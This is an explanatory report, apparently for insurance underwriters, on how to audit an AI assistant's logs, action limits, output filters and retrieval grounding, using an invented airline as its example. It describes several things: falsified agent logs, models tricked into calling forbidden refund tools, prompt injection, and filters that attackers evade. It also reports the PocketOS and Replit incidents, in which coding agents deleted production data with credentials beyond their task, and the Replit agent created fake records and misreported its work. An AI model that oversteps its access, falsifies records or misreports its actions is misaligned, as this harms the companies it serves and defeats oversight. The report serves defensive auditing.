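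Neither method shows that the airline recorded everything, because hashes and locked files protect only the conversations that reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for AI agents, says its design does not try to guarantee completeness. Zhao gives a short proof that no such design can. A month in which every refund followed the rules would produce the same log as a month that was identical except for one forbidden refund the software left out. Both logs would pass every check for alteration, so nobody could tell from the log alone which month it covered.

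In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of one coding agent program and then made the program falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs the program left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but a second log, kept outside the program, revealed the falsification each time.

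Logs can also have gaps when no one has tampered with them. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, exactly as released. In 19 of 28 runs, it failed to record some of the model's tool calls, and each of those logs looked complete. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks, which are software for building such agents, and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

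Reading a log carefully does not help much in detecting alterations. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the untouched ones, and the best AI reader flagged about half of the altered logs. Comparing each log with the outside record by fixed rules worked far better. In a later test, with the rules set in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms. The logs came from short coding tasks, so the rates may not carry over to an airline's assistant, but the argument for keeping a second record still applies.

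One of their experiments shows why the second record should cover actions rather than messages. They had the software give the model a false test result and log the same result. The record of messages to and from the model also contained the false result, and the error could be found only in a separate record of the programs that had run. Similarly, if the airline's software wrongly reported to the assistant that a refund had gone through, the provider's copy would contain the same mistake, but the payment system would show that no money had moved.

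### Records that the provider or a software vendor holds

The model provider's copy of a conversation is valuable because the airline cannot edit it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their outside record exactly. But providers often keep such copies only briefly. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic requires 30-day retention from business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Either copy would normally be deleted long before the hotel complaint arrived.

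Some deployers arrange for the provider to keep no copy. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company will not retain prompts or responses after processing a request. This helps privacy but leaves the airline's own log as the only full record of the conversation. Request counts should still be available, because OpenAI treats billing and usage statistics as separate from customer content.

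The airline's contract with its provider determines what it can get from the provider after a loss. Leung and colleagues recommend clauses on disclosing model versions, retaining logs, cooperating after an incident and handing over records. An underwriter can read the contract in an hour or so. Without these clauses, the airline may be unable to show whether the model or its own software caused the loss. That could decide the claim if the policy excludes losses caused by an upstream model, as Trout and colleagues suggest insurers may want to do.

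Companies that use AI features inside bought software, such as Microsoft Copilot in Office or an assistant in a helpdesk product, depend on the logs the vendor lets them export. An outsider should ask such a company to export the record of one planted conversation. A brochure that mentions audit logs is not enough, because the company may never have switched them on.

### Data protection and the EU AI Act

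A log detailed enough to reconstruct a loss is also a large store of personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need, keep it no longer than necessary and, in many cases, erase it on request. Leung and colleagues suggest keeping only the records needed to answer the five questions, and only for as long as someone can still bring a claim. They also suggest replacing names with codes, storing the key separately, and documenting the legal basis for keeping the data before the system goes live. In Europe that basis will typically be the company's legitimate interest in bringing or defending legal claims, which it must weigh against the customer's interests.

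A hash chain can allow messages to be erased. In the aiAuthZ design, the hashes cover a fingerprint of each message, and the message itself is stored encrypted in a separate field. The company can clear that field and record the erasure as a new entry, and the chain still passes its check. An outsider could then confirm that a conversation took place and what the system decided, but not what the assistant promised, which is the main question in the hotel complaint.

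The EU AI Act will require some companies to keep logs, but these requirements do not apply yet. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 19* requires suppliers of those systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both periods are subject to other laws, including data-protection law.

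The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

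The invented airline's assistant, which answers questions and pays small refunds, would probably not count as high-risk, so these rules would not require it to keep a log. Even where the rules apply, six months may be too short for an insurance claim. Zhao also notes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* adds that ordinary system logs miss failures of delegation and human oversight. For example, the airline's log might show that a conversation was passed to an employee, but not whether the employee saw what the assistant had already promised. Technical standards for logging were still in the final stages of approval in September 2026.

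### Good records of a bad loss

Logs prevent few losses by themselves. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a software company that serves car rental firms, in nine seconds by the founder's account. Leung and colleagues score the evidence in that case 2, compared with 1 for the Air Canada case, but the better evidence did not prevent the loss. A log can limit the damage only if someone watches it and steps in. Some cyber insurers now offer continuous monitoring for this reason.

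An underwriter should therefore give a good log little credit for reducing claims directly, but a lot for letting an auditor check the rest of the application. The auditor can use the log to count how many French replies the filter checked or to draw a random sample of conversations that went to staff. Neither check would cover the 4,000 conversations that the airline failed to record.

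## Action limits: checking what the system is unable to do

A log would show that the invented airline's assistant had paid a $5,000 refund, but only after the money was gone. An action limit should make that refund impossible. If the $200 ceiling is just a sentence in the standing instructions, the model will usually follow it, but a persuasive customer may still get more. If the payment system enforces the ceiling, it will reject a $5,000 request no matter what the model has written.

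The airline can take an ability away in several ways:

- **Narrow credentials.** A credential is a password or key that software uses to get into another system. A key that can only read bookings can't cancel them.
- **Blocked functions.** The airline removes a tool from the list the model receives, or its software rejects any call to that tool.
- **Spending caps.** These limit each payment, the number of payments, or the total over a period.
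- **Approval by a separate account.** A large refund waits until an employee releases it from a login the assistant cannot use. If the assistant can mark its own request as approved, this is no limit at all.

### How often models ignore written limits

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, gave three models 200 tasks designed to get them to use a tool outside their role. In one, somebody claiming to be the chief financial officer told a data-analysis agent to process an urgent $5,000 refund, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the refund tool. When the instructions listed the permitted tools by name and banned all others, the three models still chose a forbidden tool in 4%, 11.5% and 37% of tasks. When software removed the forbidden tools from the list, the rate was zero because the models could no longer choose them.

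Those percentages probably overstate the problem for a current assistant, because the models were small and had to pick a tool every time in the main test. In a second test, where they could decline, Haiku called no tool for 99% of the requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy. But a customer can try as often as she likes, so even a low failure rate does not make a forbidden tool call impossible.

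Models also use more powerful tools than they need when nobody is attacking them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) ran eleven models through 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three tools with narrow powers and three with broad ones, and any of the six could do the job. Six models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 10%, mostly after errors. It started with a broad tool in 5 tasks, switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35. Written instructions to prefer narrow tools reduced the use of broad ones, though less once the tools began to fail.

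### The control-boundary score

The CER framework, which also supplies the evidence score for logs, includes a score for the limits on what a system can do. The first two columns of the table below follow Leung and colleagues, and the third applies their levels to the airline's refunds.

| Score | Control boundary | At the invented airline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforceable, though written rules may exist | The instructions mention $200, but the payment system accepts any amount |
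| 1 | Some controls, but incomplete, easy to bypass or hard to verify | The refund tool checks the amount, but the same credential can pay by another route |
| 2 | Controls in regular use, monitored and built into the work | The payment system refuses more than $200 on every route, and staff review the refusals |
| 3 | Continuous monitoring against set criteria, able to detect a bypass | The airline also attempts a $201 refund automatically every night |

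Leung and colleagues treat technical limits as evidence of a boundary, human procedures as partial evidence, and instructions and policies as insufficient on their own. A technical limit works even if the model disobeys and nobody is paying attention, whereas people who approve many requests tend to look less closely at each one. Leung and colleagues concede that insurers often cover careless employees without demanding technical limits, but they think agents are different because an agent can act very fast, may hold broad credentials, can affect a whole company at once and lacks an employee's personal accountability.

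This ranking is convincing for the size of losses but less so for their number. An employee might catch a $150 refund to the wrong customer, but a payment system with a $200 limit will let it through.

The framework scores the boundary separately for misuse by a legitimate user, errors by the model and manipulation from outside, then uses the lowest score. A filter that recognises hostile messages might help against manipulation, but it would not stop a model that misreads a fare rule from refunding $900. If the airline had no other limit, it would still score 0.

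### PocketOS and Replit

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task for PocketOS, the car rental software company that lost its database. The agent was in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for trying out changes. The founder, Jer Crane, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

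The agent ran into a credential that did not match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It looked for a key and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that key to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The agent sent one delete command through Railway's programming interface (API), which ran it without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place.

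One of the agent's written rules was never to guess. Another, which it quoted afterwards, barred "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks changes to code, so the second rule did not literally cover deleting a storage volume. Whoever writes such rules has to anticipate each dangerous action. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken in a confession that made headlines. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, much weaker than the record of the delete command.

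On Saturday morning the rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's keys could be restricted. Crane wrote that they could not. Abdelwahab said that a key could be limited to a single project and environment, but admitted that the process for creating one did not make this option obvious. Either way, the key the agent found gave access to everything in the account.

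Abdelwahab also says that Railway's dashboard delayed every deletion by 48 hours so users could undo it, while the API deleted volumes immediately. An outsider who tested only the dashboard would have concluded that deletions were reversible. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

Leung and colleagues give PocketOS a control-boundary score of 0 because no technical limit enforced the instructions. They give the same score to a July 2025 incident with a coding agent from the software company Replit. During a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software, the agent reportedly deleted records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It also created about 4,000 fake user records and wrongly reported that the deletion could not be undone.

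### How to check a limit

**The outsider needs a list of every credential and tool the assistant can use.** The airline's own list is a start, but PocketOS would probably have left the key that made the damage possible off such a list, because nobody thought of it as the agent's key. The outsider should also get lists from the systems that issue the credentials. The airline's payment company, for instance, can show every key on the account. An engineer should then search for stored keys in all the files and settings that the assistant's software can read.

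**Read the permission settings.** *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives several levels at which a company can restrict an agent:

- which tools the model sees
- whether the current step needs the tool
- which values it may enter, such as an amount or a recipient
- how much data comes back
- how much authority it can pass to another agent

Some products collect these restrictions in one place. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools and blocks every call that no rule permits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the rules are written in Cedar, a language that auditors without a technical background can read. A companion program compares two versions of the rules and reports whether the new one permits more than the old one.

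Even a readable rule can be slightly wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its sample rule permits only amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. That error is harmless, but the rule also compares amounts without specifying a currency, which could be more expensive. If the airline copied it with a limit of 200, a customer who had paid in pounds might receive £199, which is well over $200.

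If payments are capped at $200 and the assistant declines a tester's request for $201, the refusal may have come from the model, which could approve the same request next time. The tester should instead send the $201 request directly to the payment tool, using the assistant's own credential. AWS provides sample code that does this with a $750 refund, which the rule must deny. The tester should also check that a $200 request goes through, because if it fails too, the payment tool may have been down.

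Testers should run most of these attempts, and certainly any that involve deletion, in an exact copy of the system. But they can try a $201 refund on their own booking in the live system, where the worst result is a $201 loss. If the airline holds an AIUC-1 certificate, it should also have a recent report to show, since the standard requires outside tests of tool calls every quarter, according to myctrl.tools.

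**The check also needs to cover other routes to the same result.** The airline's credential might also let the system issue travel vouchers, or move a passenger to a cheaper fare and pay out the difference. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends testing tools in combination, because a tool that reads private data and a tool that sends messages can together leak the data. It also warns that an update can give a read-only connection write access, so the outsider's list will go out of date.

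Limits on running totals also need testing. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026), a repost of an AWS announcement, describes a limit on an agent's total spending in a session, which blocks the next purchase once the budget is used up. A customer who opens a new chat may start a new session with a fresh budget, which a tester can check in a few minutes.

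For an assistant with only a couple of tools, like the airline's, the four steps might take two or three days.

### Applying the rule of two

The outsider can use the same list to apply the "rule of two", under which one agent should not have untrusted input, private data and the power to act all at once. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) introduced it as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to trick a model into following their orders. The outsider notes where the assistant's input comes from, what its credentials can read, and what they can change or send.

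Meta would not let an agent with all three powers, such as the airline's assistant, act without human approval or another reliable check. Its closest example is a public travel assistant that reads web pages and asks a person to confirm every reservation or payment. If that person is the traveller, the approach would not work for the airline, because the customer may be the attacker and would confirm her own refund. An employee could approve each refund instead, or ordinary software could check that the flight was cancelled and that the booking belongs to the logged-in customer. An outsider can test the software check, as with the ceiling, by sending a request that should fail.

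Meta notes that its rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. The PocketOS deletion is a good example. Leung and colleagues found no sign that outside text had prompted it, so the agent may well have had only two of the powers and satisfied the rule.

### The most the assistant can pay out in a day

Suppose the airline also limits the assistant to 50 refunds a day without approval. The assistant could then pay out at most 50 × $200, or $10,000, a day on its own. But the airline's 2,000 refunds a month come to about 67 a day, so staff would have to approve about 17 on an average day.

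The outsider can rely on the $10,000 figure only after seeing a $201 refund fail and a 51st refund fail. If the count resets at midnight, an attacker could collect $10,000 just before the reset and another $10,000 just after. The tester should also send 60 requests at once, because badly written software may approve several of them before it updates the count.

An underwriter can use this figure without knowing how often the model makes mistakes, which is not true of most safeguards. The figure is the most that could be lost in one day, and the likely loss is far lower. If nobody noticed the problem for 30 days, the total could reach $300,000.

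The ceiling covers only money that the assistant pays out itself. Air Canada had to honour a refund rule its chatbot invented, even though the chatbot paid out nothing. Leung and colleagues give that system a control-boundary score of 1, because the correct policy existed but nothing reliably made the chatbot's answers follow it.

A cap on refunds would not stop the assistant from showing one passenger another's booking. A spending limit also doesn't show whether anyone authorised the commitment behind a payment. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that renews a subscription. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody gave it the job of signing contracts. The cap also does not apply to the hotel bill that the airline's assistant promised to pay in March, because the assistant made that promise without calling any tool.

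## Output filters: checking what they catch and what they miss

An output filter could have stopped the promise to pay the hotel bill only if its makers had designed it to look for such promises. Most ready-made filters look for hate, violence, sexual content and similar harms, and the promise contained none of these.

### Three kinds of filter

**Rules** match words and patterns. The airline could block any reply that contains a card number, or the word "refund" close to an amount above $200. An outsider can read such rules in minutes. But the refund rule would block a correct explanation of a $600 refund that staff had approved, and it would let through a promise such as "we'll take care of your hotel".

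**Trained classifiers** are models that learn from labelled examples to score each reply, often between 0 and 1 for each type of harm. The airline's software blocks the reply if a score reaches a set threshold. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) examined five commercial classifier services and found that the customer decides how to act on the scores. Two companies can therefore buy the same filter and have very different safeguards.

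**Judges** are LLMs that read the reply alongside a written policy and return a verdict. A judge can apply the airline's own rules, such as a ban on promising compensation, but its verdict can depend on details that should not matter. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the question. In 4 of 12 tests, the judge went from mostly flagging harmless text to mostly missing harmful text, or the reverse. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) rewrote replies in another style without changing their content. In this small test of 50 harmful replies, the number that one judge missed rose from 6 to 18.

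Many assistants display a reply while the model is still writing it. *PGuard* (2026), an Alibaba paper about a filter that checks replies as the model writes them, points out that a check on the finished reply comes too late for anything the customer has already read. Of the unsafe replies that Alibaba's filter detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text. An outsider should find out whether the airline holds back each reply until the check is complete.

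### What the threshold decides

Suppose the airline's filter is a classifier that checks one reply in each of the month's 100,000 conversations, and 100 of those replies (0.1%) are harmful enough to block. This table uses invented figures to show what might happen at three thresholds.

| Block at a score of | Harmful replies caught | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
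|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 60 | 40 | 100 | 38% |
| 0.5 or more | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.2 or more | 98 | 2 | 4,995 | 2% |

At the middle threshold, the filter blocks 90% of harmful replies and 1% of harmless ones. With 100 harmful replies and 99,900 harmless ones, it correctly blocks 90 and wrongly blocks 999, so only about 8% of its blocks are correct.

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm without considering how rare the harm is. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel on this fallacy. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) does the same calculation for defences against deception. If harm made up 1% of traffic instead of 0.1%, the share of correct alarms would rise to 47.6% with the same filter. The paper suggests checking only high-value decisions, where harm is probably more common. The airline could run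 an expensive judge only on replies that mention money.

The calculation also shows that a filter's results in one setting reveal little about its results in another. *StepShield* (2026) tested filters on records of AI agents, 8.1% of which showed an agent misbehaving. A judge caught 95.4% of these and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the rest, so about 60% of its alarms were right. A set of fixed rules caught 86% but wrongly flagged 78% of the rest, so only 9% of its alarms were right. At the airline, where 0.1% of replies are harmful, less than 2% of the alarms from a judge with the same error rates would be right.

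Whether 999 wrongly blocked replies are a fair price for 90 correct blocks depends on what each mistake costs. Hu gives a formula for the average cost of a filter's errors:

*R* = (1 − *π*) × *FA* + *π* × *λ* × *Miss*

Here *π* is the share of replies that are harmful, *FA* is the share of harmless replies the filter flags, *Miss* is the share of harmful replies it misses, and *λ* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. With no filter, the airline's *R* is 0.001*λ*. With the threshold at 0.5, *R* is about 0.01 + 0.0001*λ*, which is lower when *λ* exceeds about 11. If a wrongly blocked reply costs $3 in staff time, the filter saves money when the average harmful reply costs more than about $33. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch 8 more harmful replies and block 3,996 more harmless ones, so each additional harmful reply caught would cost about $1,500.

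The airline bears the full cost of false alarms, but its insurer covers part of the cost of harm, so the airline has a reason to set a higher threshold than the underwriter would like and to raise it further when customers complain about blocked answers.

### How filters did in independent tests

Several widely used filters miss far more than 10% of harmful text. Hu tested four on items from public datasets, about half of them harmful. Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma missed so many partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. An airline that bought it to catch other types would have the same problem.

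General-purpose models used as judges varied even more. One small model flagged 85% of harmless items, and another missed 54% of harmful ones. The more recent GPT-5.4 mini missed 19% and wrongly flagged 10%.

The same filter can also err in opposite directions on different data. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to their five services in 2024, with no access to the underlying models. On a set of short, openly hateful posts, OpenAI's filter missed 9% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged 41% of the others. On a set in which the hate was mostly implied, it missed 53% and wrongly flagged 9%. OpenAI may have improved the filter since, but a single advertised error rate would still mean little without the data used to measure it.

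False alarms on everyday traffic are just as hard to predict. In the *PGuard* tests, one version of Alibaba's earlier filter, Qwen3Guard, blocked 0.46% of replies in one collection of ordinary exchanges and 3.94% in another. At those rates, it would block 460 or 3,940 of the airline's replies a month. The paper counts both collections as harmless. If the second contained some harmful replies, its actual false-alarm rate would be lower.

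The most useful example for an underwriter is *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers from the security vendor Sangfor and two universities describe the company's own filter in live use. On a public test, the filter had an F1 score of 86 out of 100, a measure that is high only when a filter catches most harmful items and raises few false alarms. But on test items drawn from live traffic about gambling, it caught only 43% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 18% of the rest. Ming and colleagues say such gaps come to light mainly through customers, and give a bank as an example.

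After retraining, the filter caught 99% of the harmful gambling items and wrongly flagged 1.5%, while its score on the public test rose only from 86 to 87. Anyone who followed only the public score would have missed both the gap and the repair. Sangfor has more to gain from reporting the repair than from reporting the gap.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) found similar gaps across 19 filters and eight fields. Filters that did well in one field often did poorly in another, and newer versions of a filter were not always better at catching common harms.

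Scores on public test items can overstate how well a filter works, because its developer may have trained it on those items. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared ten filters on published items and on 145 new ones. The filter with the best overall score was right on 91.0% of the published items but only 33.8% of the new ones. The new items may also have been harder, though another filter's score fell by only 6.5 points. Determined attackers can defeat filters, so a good result on ordinary traffic does not show how well a filter would resist them.

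A filter's accuracy also depends on the language. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight filters on conversations in English and ten African languages, each with a written policy. The F1 score of gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, an OpenAI model, fell from 95 in English to 52 when both the conversation and the policy were in an African language. When only the conversation was in an African language, the score was 81. Llama Guard 3 fell from 50 to 38, but PolyGuard, a multilingual filter, rose from 58 to 61. The researchers used machine translation, which may explain part of the falls. Scores would probably fall less in French or Spanish, but the airline should have to show that.

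### How to check a filter

An outsider can easily confirm that a filter exists. An engineer shows them the setting, and they send a few prewritten harmful replies straight to the filter in a copy of the system. Asking the assistant to produce harmful replies is less reliable, since the model may refuse first. Some providers mark their own blocks. In *RefusalBench* (2026), every refusal from Anthropic's models in a preliminary test came back as a content-filter notice, which a tester can tell apart from a written refusal.

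It is much harder to confirm how many harmful replies the filter misses in real traffic and whether it covers every channel and language. Confirming both takes four steps.

**An outsider needs the filter's thresholds and their change history.** There may be many thresholds. *PGuard* has separate ones for each category of harm, for requests and replies, and for text and images. The history should date every change to a threshold or to the filter itself. Ming and colleagues describe six new versions of Sangfor's filter after the one that went live on 30 March 2026, most or all of them within about three months, so a test from March would have been out of date by summer.

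The outsider should also ask which data the airline used to choose the threshold. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes its best thresholds as only exploratory, because the researchers chose and tested them on the same data.

To test the filter, the outsider writes perhaps 200 harmful replies of the kinds the airline worries about, such as one that reveals another passenger's booking, and takes 2,000 harmless replies from the airline's log. Two people label each reply separately, and the airline does not see the set beforehand. If the filter catches 180 of the 200, its catch rate on replies like these is probably between 85% and 93%. If it flags 20 of the 2,000, its false-alarm rate is probably between 0.6% and 1.5%. If each person spends a minute per reply, the labelling takes about 73 hours of work in total.

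The harmless replies should include some that look suspicious, such as a correct explanation of a large refund. The harmful ones should appear in every language the airline serves.

**Checking a filter requires sampling both the replies it blocked and the replies it passed.** Reading 200 of the 1,089 blocked replies gives a fair estimate of how many blocks were right. It is harder to estimate how many of the 98,911 passed replies were harmful. If the outsider reads 3,000 of them at random and finds nothing harmful, there could still be up to 99 harmful replies among the 98,911, by the rule of three (95% confidence). If the filter caught 90 harmful replies and missed 99, its catch rate could be as low as 48%.

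Reading the passed replies with the highest scores is more efficient, if the airline logs the scores. This finds harm that the filter nearly caught, but it misses types of harm that the filter doesn't recognise, because those replies get low scores. To help find them, the outsider can go through the past year's complaints about the assistant's replies, pick out the replies that were harmful, and look up what the filter did with each one.

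Comparing block rates across channels and languages can reveal replies that the filter never checks. Suppose it blocks 1.1% of the airline's English replies. If it also checks the 20,000 monthly replies in other languages, it should block roughly 220 of them. If the log shows no blocks in those languages, the filter almost certainly never checked them.

If a filter includes word rules, the outsider can test them even more quickly. The airline adds a made-up word to the block list in a copy of the system, and the outsider asks the assistant to repeat the word on the website, in the app and in each language. If the word appears in the app, the app's replies do not go through those rules. They might still go through the classifier, so the classifier needs its own test.

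### Why a count of blocked replies proves little

A deployer may offer the number of blocked replies as evidence, because its software can count them automatically. The airline could truthfully report that its filter "stopped 1,089 replies last month", although 999 of them were harmless.

Even the number of correct blocks would not show how much a filter misses. A filter that catches 90% of 100 harmful replies and one that catches 9% of 1,000 both make 90 correct blocks, but the first misses 10 and the second misses 910. If blocks double from one month to the next, the model may have become worse, the airline may have lowered the threshold, or a few customers may have repeated the same request.

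The count may also include harm that would never have happened. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set seven filters so that each flagged 1% of harmless requests, then ran them on 647 harmful ones and checked which of those the model would answer. Depending on the filter and the wording, the filters caught requests the model refused anyway 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as requests it answered.

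For example, when the requests stated their aim plainly, the model answered 71 and refused 576. Llama Guard 3 flagged 35% of those the model answered and 83% of those it refused. Only about 25 of the filter's about 500 correct flags were on requests the model answered, and it missed the other 46 that the model answered.

Karne's filters check requests. The problem should be smaller for a filter that checks replies, because a refusal normally contains nothing to flag. But many products check both, so an outsider should ask for separate counts for requests and replies.

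An underwriter would learn more from an estimate of how many harmful replies got through, along with the sample used to make it. Even that estimate would leave out the hotel promise if the people who read the sample had not checked the policy pages.

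## Retrieval grounding: checking that answers follow the documents

A reader has to look up the airline's hotel policy to tell that the promise to pay the hotel bill was wrong. Retrieval grounding is meant to give the model that policy before it answers.

### From policy page to answer

The invented airline's software splits its 400 policy pages in advance into passages of a few paragraphs and builds an index of them. A keyword index records which words appear in which passage. An embedding index stores a long list of numbers for each passage, computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

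When a customer asks about hotels after a cancellation, the software computes the same kind of numbers for her question and picks the passages that match best, perhaps five. The model receives these passages with the question and writes an answer, often with links to the pages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. RAG doesn't force the model to keep to the passages, so it may still answer from what it learned in training.

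In many newer assistants, the model itself decides whether to search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 questions to models from four companies. GPT-5.3 searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. So if an airline says only that its assistant "has access to" the policy pages, an outsider still doesn't know how often the assistant uses them. The outsider can find out by counting the policy answers in the log that have no retrieved passage.

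### Four ways an answer can go wrong

| Failure | At the invented airline | How an outsider recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or outdated document | The index still holds last year's hotel rule | The retrieved passage differs from the policy in force, or no page covers the question |
| Wrong passage | The search returns the rule for delays instead of cancellations | The right page is in the index but not among the retrieved passages |
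| Answer departs from the passage | The passage covers overnight delays only, and the answer leaves that out | The log shows the right passage beside a wrong answer |
| Citation does not support the claim | The answer links to the baggage page | The claim does not appear on the linked page, even if it is true |

An outsider needs the retrieved text to tell whether a wrong answer came from the search or the model, which is one reason to keep that text in the log. If the log lacks it, the outsider can ask the question again in a copy of the system and supply the right passage by hand. The search was probably at fault if the answer is now correct, and the model was if it is still wrong.

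*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) ran this comparison on a simulated bank with 698 policy documents. The best assistant completed 25.5% of the tasks. When the researchers gave the assistants the necessary documents, the best result rose only to 39.7%, so most failures had little to do with search. The tasks were far harder than a question about hotels, requiring about 19 documents and 10 tool calls on average. Newer models would probably do better.

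Missing documents can cause worse answers than untidy documents. In *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents built customer-support assistants from the files of simulated companies. The researchers deleted the clause naming the team responsible for a certain kind of request. The assistants should have left the team blank or passed the case to a person. Assistants built by six of the seven agents failed every such case. They sent the requests to a team named only in a retired note and told the customer they had done so.

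An outdated page is hard for a search engine to spot, because the old and new versions of a rule are almost identical. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of two notes about a service's port, one listing 8000 and the other, written after a move, listing 8080. A question about the port matches both equally well. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested how outdated documents affect answers, using questions that two models had answered correctly without any documents. When given an outdated document, one model got 30% of these questions wrong and the other 37%.

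This can happen even when the search scores well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) compared two ways of storing facts that returned the same top result for every test question. With no dates shown, answer accuracy still differed between the two by 29.5 percentage points for one model and 65.6 for another. If the airline reports that its search "finds the right page 98% of the time", an outsider should ask which other pages the search returns with it.

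### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled against the airline in a small-claims case over its chatbot, even though the correct policy was one click away.

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline said it would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

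Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to be accurate. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them. It had to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

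The decision does not establish that the chatbot's wrong answer was an LLM hallucination, though people often describe it as one. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and the wrong rule may have come from a prewritten script. Either way, a link to the right page did not protect the airline, so an underwriter can learn little about its exposure by counting answers with working links.

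### The test of "hallucination-free" legal tools

In 2023 and 2024, the legal publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sold research assistants with strong claims about hallucinations. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Neither company published evidence. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested the claims as outsiders in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024).

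The researchers, mostly at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. They pasted each question into the products by hand and graded the answers themselves. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. Refusals and correct answers without a citation counted as incomplete.

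LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one in six questions. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on a third. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI avoided many errors by giving incomplete answers to 62% of questions. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

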